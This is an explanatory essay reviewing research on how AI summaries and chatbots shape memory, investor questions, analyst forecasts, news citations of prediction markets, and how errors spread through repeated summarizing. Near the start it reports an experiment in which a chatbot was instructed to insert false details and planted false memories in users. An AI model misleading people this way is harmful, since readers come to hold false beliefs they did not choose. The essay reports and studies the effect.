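But nobody in the experiment had a reason to care about the sign. A trader with money in the pump maker would probably pay more attention to the size of the lost contract, and a loyal supporter of the minister might reject a summary that criticized him. The experiment also tested a changed detail, while the models most often left details out. People who watched the car hit the pedestrian would presumably remember the collision even if the summary omitted it. Omissions would probably do more harm to people who never saw the original.

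*Slip through the chat*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab, describes an experiment in which 180 people read articles about a shoplifting case in Britain, the funding of drug development and Thai politics after the 2023 election. Some then read AI summaries of the articles, and others discussed them with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots introduced false details. People who talked to the misleading chatbot were 2.92 times as likely to form false memories as people who had only the original articles. The misleading summaries had a much weaker effect.

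According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, misleading summaries and chats led people to believe more that was false, retain less of the real information, and feel less confident about what they did remember. The exact ratio is uncertain, since five groups of equal size would have had only 36 people each. The chatbot also had instructions to mislead, which ordinary chatbots don't.

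If conversation is more persuasive than a summary, a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake may also make her remember it longer. The factory worker might forget a false line about the second factory by the weekend, but she probably won't if she has discussed the closing date with a chatbot.

### How much people learn

Most claims in AI summaries are correct, so it also matters how much readers learn from them. *Generating the Past* (2025) reports two experiments on summaries of historical events. People recalled more facts after reading AI summaries than after reading human-written texts from blogs and Wikipedia. The first experiment had only 193 participants. Both experiments also covered history, where the facts are mostly settled, and chatbots do worst on news that is still changing.

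Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of AI conversations and web searches on political knowledge in Britain. Conversations with AI made people more likely to believe true statements about political issues and less likely to believe false ones, about as much as searching for themselves did. This is one of the more reassuring results on the subject because the study measured belief in false statements as well as true ones. It also implies that chatbots add little to public knowledge if they only replace searches. They would add more if they reached people who would otherwise have looked up nothing.

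*Research Summary*, a note for teachers, describes seven studies with more than 10,000 participants in which people learned more from web searches than from summaries by language models, even when the summaries had real links. According to the note, people learn by sorting and combining sources themselves, and a finished summary spares them that work.

These findings may be compatible. A short, clear text may be the best way to learn that a contract brought in 22% of the pump maker's sales and 3% of its profit. Someone who has compared those figures with the annual report is more likely to understand why losing the contract matters less than it seems. People who read the summary would do better on a test of recall, but those who searched might do better on a test of understanding.

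### What investors ask about

The best field evidence on summaries of company documents is about attention. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a Chinese platform that hosts online investor calls added AI summaries to the pages of randomly chosen companies. Chinese companies usually hold such a call soon after publishing their annual report, and anyone who registers can type in questions. The sample had 762 companies with a summary and 343 without. Each summary reduced a report of roughly 200 pages to five bullet points. For half of the companies with summaries, the points were also labeled positive, negative or neutral.

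Companies with summaries received an average of 19.86 questions, 39% more than the 14.27 for the others. The researchers estimate the effect at 46%. Attendance didn't clearly rise, so the extra questions came mostly from people who would have joined the call anyway.

The summaries also influenced what investors asked about. For every company, including those whose investors never saw it, the researchers had AI write a summary, which let them check how often questions matched its topics. The match was 57% with the summary visible and 50% without. Multiplying these shares by the average number of questions gives a rough breakdown:

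| Questions per call | Without summary | With summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a topic in the summary | 7.1 | 11.3 | +4.2 |
| On another topic | 7.1 | 8.5 | +1.4 |
| Total | 14.3 | 19.9 | +5.6 |

About three-quarters of the extra questions were therefore on topics in the summary. Investors who had asked nothing the year before were the most likely to follow the summary, and they picked up negative points more often than positive ones. Experienced investors moved towards topics the summary left out. A summary can thus draw newcomers to the same topics while pushing experienced investors towards others, which is better for a market than everyone following the same five points.

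The experiment didn't test whether investors understood the companies better or believed anything false. Someone who asked about a risk could have understood it or been misled by a bullet point. However, executives gave longer answers with more figures and evidence, even to questions on other topics, which gave everyone on the call more information. Trading volume was also higher for companies with summaries, but the extra trades could have been good or bad.

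The size of the effect is a little surprising, because the average summary received only 23 clicks, about 10% of the number of participants. If all the extra questions came from people who had clicked, they asked about one extra question for every four clicks. Some people who hadn't clicked probably asked questions after seeing other investors' questions, since the platform publishes each question with its answer. Most clicks came during the call, so investors were using the summary to find something to ask rather than to prepare. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2024.

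A study by Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp connects trading with what readers remember. LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* describes the May 2026 version. The researchers compare trading and returns after 1,734 *Wall Street Journal* articles about 158 companies, published between July 2024 and June 2025. About a third of the articles had an AI summary. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how well graduate business students recalled articles they had read with or without an AI summary.

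LeCompte's public notice describes the study's design but not its results. The design is useful because it combines trading data with an experiment on students. If the newspaper tended to add summaries to more important articles, trading would differ even if nobody read the summaries. The experiment avoids this problem by assigning articles to students at random. Better recall and a faster price reaction would support the view that summaries help investors learn. If trading increased but recall didn't, the summaries might only be attracting attention.

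### Analysts with more information and worse forecasts

Financial analysts forecast companies' earnings, so researchers can compare their forecasts with the actual results. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studies the data service FactSet, which gave its subscribers an AI tool called Mercury at no extra cost in December 2023. Mercury answers questions about financial data and draws charts, so it does more than summarize.

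The study covers 46,853 observations from American analysts' reports between January 2022 and October 2024. It compares the change in reports that cite FactSet with the change in other reports:

effect = (FactSet after − FactSet before) − (others after − others before)

The number of sources in FactSet reports rose by an estimated 26% relative to other reports. For example, if FactSet reports had gone from 10 sources to 13.6 while other reports went from 10 to 11, the effect would be 2.6 sources, or 26% of the starting level. FactSet reports also covered 24% more topics, used 21% more methods of analysis, and were more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement.

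Yet the analysts' forecasts became less accurate relative to others. The decline was concentrated among analysts with the most to process, such as those who covered more complicated sets of companies, had smaller teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Xue and colleagues trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the same information. Its accuracy didn't fall, which suggests the information was good enough and the analysts had too little time to weigh it.

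The reports mixed good and bad signals more often, which would make them harder to weigh. An analyst covering the pump maker might learn in one morning about the lost contract, a promising new product, a rise in steel prices and a rival's problems. She would know more than a colleague who read only the filing, but may still make a worse forecast. Investors also seemed to find such reports less useful, since they traded less in response to them.

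Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether the analyst had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the group citing it changed during the study. They tried to rule out the resulting bias by comparing analysts with themselves and by defining the group according to analysts' or brokers' earlier reliance on FactSet. They found no similar changes for three rival data services, which makes a general trend an unlikely explanation but doesn't prove that Mercury was responsible.

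Ko, Gao and Leung (2026), in *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?*, found that after Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of earnings calls, analysts' average forecast for a company was further from its actual earnings, and their forecasts differed more from one another. Both changes were larger for big companies. The findings are preliminary, and earnings may simply have become harder to predict.

The increase in disagreement is unexpected if one thinks that shared summaries make everyone err alike. With σ (the typical individual error) and ρ (the correlation between errors) as in Ross and colleagues' formula, the typical spread between forecasts is σ√(1 − ρ), which shrinks as errors become more alike. For 20 analysts, the figures might be:

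| Situation | σ | ρ | Typical error of the average forecast | Typical spread between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summaries | 1 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Errors become more alike | 1 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Each analyst's errors become larger | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Ko and colleagues found that both quantities rose, as in the last row. A higher correlation alone can't explain that, though it may have accompanied larger individual errors. If the summaries were responsible, they seem to have made individual analysts less accurate. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that information tools can leave busy analysts worse off, but a three-line summary should reduce overload. Analysts might instead have skipped the full call and made different guesses about what the summaries left out.

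Xue and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9% of analysts said AI improved their forecasts and 55% worried about errors or bias. The road-sign experiment suggests that such caution may not be enough, since people's trust in AI made no detectable difference to the effect.

### Agreement without more knowledge

People can also be wrong about how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, participants said they were sceptical of the summaries and preferred reviews by other users. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants said it was. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. Surveys that ask people whether AI affects their views may therefore underestimate its effect.

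The slant of a summary can also change decisions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which 83.7% of participants said they would buy a product after reading AI summaries of positive reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews. Leaving out a reviewer's minor complaints could be enough to cause this, without anyone believing anything false. The result may not apply to shares or political parties, though. People usually know more about the party they vote for than about a product they have just seen.

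For *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) took political opinion headlines and the short descriptions below them from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, and chose the ten that conservatives trusted least. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them. In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism". The 176 Republicans who took part didn't find the new versions more trustworthy or more complete, and they were no more open to considering the opinion. But a separate group of conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the new ones slightly less biased (59.4 versus 63.1 on a scale from 0 to 100).

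In the second experiment, the model could change the framing. The original headline about the Civil Rights Act called a presidential order a "license to discriminate". The new version reported that people saw the order as permitting discrimination, and separated that claim from the order's stated purpose. Conservatives now gave higher ratings for trustworthiness and completeness, and were more willing to consider the opinion. Liberals, whom the researchers included this time, didn't react against the changes.

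This is evidence that AI can make people more receptive to news from the other side, but not that they learned anything or changed their minds, since participants rated headlines and answered no factual questions. The rewriting also wasn't neutral. The model was instructed to use a conservative style of communication, and the new description mentioned simplifying hiring regulations, a purpose missing from the original headline and description. Readers may trust such a version more because it is fairer or because it flatters them, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

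Feroz and Kunst also asked six OpenAI models to play the part of the participants. All six predicted that changing single words would work, but it had no effect on the real participants. Three also wrongly predicted that liberals would react against the new framing. A publisher that tested its summaries only on simulated readers could therefore badly misjudge how real readers would respond.

Discussion is another possible route to agreement. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) added AI summaries to simulated social media discussions in two experiments. People wrote better comments but engaged less. Better arguments might bring opinions closer together, but they could also help people defend the views they already hold. If fewer people take part, those who remain may be less typical of the public.

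### Measuring an effect on a whole public

None of these experiments shows that AI summaries have changed what a whole population knows or believes. Researchers or a platform chose the texts and showed them to people. In ordinary life, many people would never see a given summary, and others would hear a different account from a colleague or the evening news.

A rough calculation shows how much this dilutes an error. Suppose that 10% of the people in the factory town use a chatbot for news, that one in twenty of them asks about the pump maker, and that all of them get the same wrong answer. If 39% of those people absorb it, as in the simple model of the road sign experiment, the share of the town with the false belief rises by

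0.10 × 0.05 × 0.39 ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. If the same error appeared at the top of a search page that a third of the town read, the increase would be about 13 points.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To achieve that when comparing two groups with a yes-or-no question, they need roughly

n = 4/d²

people in each group, where d is the difference in proportions and about half of people answer yes. They would need about 240 people per group to detect a difference of 13 points, but about a million to detect one of 0.2 points. A survey could therefore find the effect of a widely read error, while the effect of a single bad chatbot answer would be invisible. Many small errors could still add up to something important if they all pointed in the same direction.

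To measure the effect on public opinion, a search engine or large news service could switch its AI summaries on in randomly chosen towns and off in others for several months. Randomizing whole towns would capture the effect on people who never read a summary but hear about the news from neighbours who did. Researchers would survey random samples of all residents, including those who don't follow the news, before the trial, during it and some weeks after it ends. Because people in the same town influence each other, the study would need many towns and more respondents than one that randomized individuals.

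The survey would need separate questions for each outcome. To find out whether people knew more, researchers could ask about facts in official records, such as whether the pump maker had announced job cuts. To measure false beliefs, they could ask about errors that had appeared in the summaries, without having to plant any, alongside false statements that had not appeared anywhere. To find out whether people agreed more, they could ask for opinions about the minister, but they would need to compare how widely the answers were spread as well as the average. If half the town became more critical of him and half less, the average could stay the same while disagreement grew.

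## What happens when summaries, prices and news reports feed on one another

The false line about the second factory might do little harm if it stayed in one summary, but someone may sell the pump maker's shares because of it. A journalist may then report that the price has fallen, and a chatbot may cite the article as a sign of trouble at the company. Each step can make the error look better supported, or give somebody a chance to notice and correct it.

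### Prices that become news

If traders sell a share because of news the reader already has, the fall in its price isn't fresh evidence about the company. It can look like fresh evidence when an article reports it, and about a fifth of the items from Benzinga's outside contributors reported a fall in a share price. Investors can also learn from the price itself. In Shimao's model, investors retrained their forecasts on prices that other people's AI had changed.

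Prediction markets are the easiest place to see prices become news. People there trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of $0.62 implies a probability of 62%. A newspaper could report that traders give a minister a 62% chance of resigning, although one large bet might have produced that figure.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, linked 173.7 million trades on the prediction market Polymarket in 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned such markets. They found 44,976 "dislocations", in which the implied probability moved by at least five percentage points while unusually heavy trading pushed in the same direction. Trading counted as unusually heavy if it ranked in the top tenth for that market over the previous 30 days.

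The researchers compared weeks with a dislocation to ordinary weeks in the same market with similar topics and amounts of coverage. They calculated the share of articles quoting the market's odds among those that seemed to concern its question, so a busy election week would not raise the figure by itself. In the three days after a dislocation, this share was about 33% higher than in the market's ordinary weeks.

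The size of the increase depends on the method and the topic. A model of citation counts put the rate at about 2.5 times its usual level. In 2025, the year the researchers set aside to check the patterns from 2024, the share roughly doubled for sports and rose by about half for politics and finance. The pattern also passed the check for cryptocurrency, though the rise was only 2%. It failed for technology, culture and weather.

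Ibrahim and Zaki don't conclude that the market influenced the media, because the same event can affect both. If the minister's closest aide resigned, traders would push up the odds that the minister would resign too, and journalists would write about him and quote the odds, even if they hadn't noticed the price move. About 74% of first citations came after the dislocation, but that could be because traders can act on news before a journalist has finished writing about it.

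The study also tested whether someone could cheaply move a market's price and get the press to report it. A market's earlier trading volume predicted press citations far better than the size of the price move did. From the least to the most prominent fifth of markets, the money that typically accompanied a five-point move rose from about $5,200 to $57,000, while the chance of a citation within a week rose from 0.55% to 6.93%. Dividing the money by the chance of a citation gives between $0.7 million and $1 million per cited move at every level of prominence. Spending that much wouldn't guarantee coverage, and a manipulator could recover some of the money by selling the contracts later. But the result suggests that the main risk is in prominent markets and comes from people with a lot to spend.

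These data cover only the first part of the loop. They can't show whether readers or AI tools changed their estimates because of the quoted odds, or whether anyone then traded on them.

### Five summaries of one report

Suppose a news agency reports that the pump maker will close its second factory. The factory worker thought this 20% likely beforehand, and she believes such a report is three times as likely to appear if the company really plans to close the factory. Bayes' rule gives her new odds, meaning the probability that the factory will close divided by the probability that it won't:

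new odds = old odds × 3 = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

This is a probability of 43%. Now suppose that she has seen the report only through five AI summaries on different apps, and treats them as five independent reports. She multiplies by 3 five times:

new odds = 0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75

She is now 98% sure, although her evidence justifies being only 43% sure. If she also counts the fall in the share price and an article about that fall as evidence, she will become even more confident. Other people's reactions can also look like confirmation, for example when WallStreetBets commenters adopt the tone of an AI-written post.

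Reports with a common source are not always worthless as confirmation, however. Two journalists may each phone the same union official, and the second may catch something that the first misheard. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth if each is right 65% of the time. The last column applies their figures to someone who starts at 50%:

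| Correlation between reports being right | Worth in independent reports | Justified probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Telling an AI system to count each source once can make its estimates worse. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four recent models, which they also told how reliable and how closely related the reports were. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. Following it made them discard good evidence, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent, but more accurate when the reports were exact copies.

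Nobody has published such figures for real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed four older models reports of 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. When a claim had three reports, they came from three invented news outlets.

| Model | Accepted after one report | After three identical reports | After three reworded reports |
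|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

The last column is the closest to AI summaries, which rarely repeat one another word for word. Three differently worded reports from three outlets could well have been independent, and the models had no other information about these people. But most of the models also did badly when told that the reports had a common source. After a note that the reworded reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the false claims fell to 36%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 97% of them. When the reports were identical and a note gave their common source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones.

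Copying was common in the news before chatbots. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet, usually because the outlets used the same news agency, had the same owner or had licensed the same text.

Errors also pass more easily between AI models that tend to make the same mistakes, so these models may confirm one another's errors. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is more likely to adopt another source's mistake when it matches a wrong answer the model already found plausible.

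### Summaries of summaries

AI tools often summarize text that is itself based on a summary. For example, a chatbot may condense a news article that a journalist wrote from an AI summary of a filing. Some systems do this by design, such as *ORACLE* (2025), a news-analysis tool that summarizes groups of articles and then summarizes those summaries.

Researchers test the effects of repetition by passing text from one language model to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models that are now well out of date. Rude language disappeared almost immediately. Tone, difficulty and length also drifted, in directions that depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them. The texts drifted least when the models were told to rephrase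 them without changing their meaning, and most when told to continue them.

Unlike that study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) checked facts. Small models translated news articles into another language and back again, up to 100 times. The facts survived fairly well with French but not with Thai. In one article, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined instead, and by the hundredth, a small car had been compensated after an explosion.

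Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, reduced the damage. With the temperature near zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. A stricter instruction not to add, omit or alter anything also helped. These results may not carry over to everyday news, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones, and news is rarely translated through Thai ten times.

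A newer model lost details instead of inventing explosions. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), copies of Gemini 3 Flash passed along a 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, and each copy had to share the important parts with the next. After 100 steps, about 50 words and 34% of the original 26 details remained, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step, and quotations and percentages lasted little longer.

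The early losses matter most for news, which may pass through two or three summaries but not 100. But the instruction partly causes these losses, because a model told to pick out the important parts has to drop something. The main figures also come from one invented article.

A text can lose hedges without becoming more confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed along ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all of them ended up moderately confident. That tone would exaggerate a rumour about the second factory and understate a confirmed closure, so someone at the end of the chain couldn't tell from it how good the evidence had been. People found texts from the end of such chains more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

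Checking the original source prevents most of this loss. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to remember 12 facts from a long document. The agent kept between 33% and 56% of them when it repeatedly replaced its notes with a summary, but about 95% when it could look up the stored original.

### Companies that write for machines

Companies know that software reads their filings, and they can adapt their wording to suit it. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) finds that the automated share of downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 39% in 2003 to 78% in 2016.

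Much of the software of that period judged tone by counting positive and negative words. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, and it soon became a standard tool. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, found that companies with many automated downloads began to avoid the listed words only after the list was published. These companies made no such change for words on an older general list from Harvard, which strongly suggests that managers had the software in mind.

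The change was small. When the automated share of downloads was one standard deviation higher, listed negative words made up 0.1 percentage points less of the text, or about 50 fewer words in a report of 50,000. Voice-analysis software also rated managers of these companies as more positive and excited on earnings calls. According to Cao's abstract of the published version, companies adapted more if they needed outside financing or faced less risk of lawsuits.

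A language model is harder to fool by swapping words, because it can recognise that a contract that "will not continue" has been lost. Many professionals now use such models to read for them. In a May 2026 survey of 100 large institutional investors, described in *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026), 16% said they used AI all the time to analyse transcripts of earnings calls. But a company might still be able to bury bad news. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) points out that a model that can find a footnote when asked does not necessarily take it into account in its overall judgement.

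Companies might also respond by disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* argues that AI errors make silence more attractive. If a chatbot sometimes invents a forecast for a company that never issued one, investors can't be sure which companies are silent, and they trust real forecasts less. After ChatGPT's launch, companies followed by analysts with technical backgrounds became less likely to issue forecasts, relative to other companies. The relative drop was 19.8% of the average rate. Prices absorbed these companies' forecasts faster, but the total information in prices did not clearly increase.

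The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody observed which analysts used ChatGPT and AI may have made those companies' earnings harder to forecast for other reasons. The data also end in 2023.

Companies also use AI to write. *More Than Human* studied earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-written language was more positive but apparently didn't help managers mislead investors. Managers with the strongest reasons to mislead used it less. So far, the evidence that companies adjust their tone and what they leave unsaid for machine readers is stronger than the evidence that they deceive them.

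### Whether correction outruns repetition

A simple model shows when an error dies out. Suppose each uncorrected copy of the false line about the second factory leads to r new copies, and someone corrects a share c of those before they spread further. The number of uncorrected copies is then multiplied at each step by

m = r × (1 − c)

If each copy leads to two more and corrections reach 60% of them, m is 0.8 and the error fades after about 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 uncorrected copies, including the original. If corrections reach only 40%, m is 1.2 and the error keeps spreading until people lose interest in the story.

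A trader who knows better can profit by buying the pump maker's shares after the false line has pushed them too low. A Polymarket contract eventually pays out or expires worthless, but a share has no settlement date, so she may have to wait while more articles about the falling price bring in more sellers. Even if trading corrects the price, the articles still need correcting.

A publisher's correction doesn't reach existing summaries or the copies at other outlets. If summaries link to the first source, readers who click can find the correction and see that five summaries share one origin. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that journalists who quote odds also give the market's name, the contract's wording, the time and the recent trading volume, much as they give a poll's sample size and dates.

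AI systems could do some of this sorting themselves. Metales and colleagues grouped copied reports and showed a model only one from each group. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, this reduced the share of false claims that the model phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9% for copies and 14% for AI rewrites. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Ordinary text matching had missed every AI rewrite, so the researchers instead checked whether a later report contained any new names, dates or figures. But the method caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written their own articles from the same source. It also can't stop people who coordinate a lie without copying one another.

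To test whether corrections spread faster than the errors are repeated, researchers could collect errors that news organisations have publicly corrected, then ask chatbots and search engines about them every day for several months. If corrections do spread faster, the share of answers with the error should fall steadily, and the articles they cite should lead back to the corrected version. For prediction markets, researchers could compare newsrooms before and after they start displaying live odds, as Dow Jones agreed to do in January 2026. For company filings, they could check whether share prices rise after unusually soft wording about bad news, then fall back when the next results come out.
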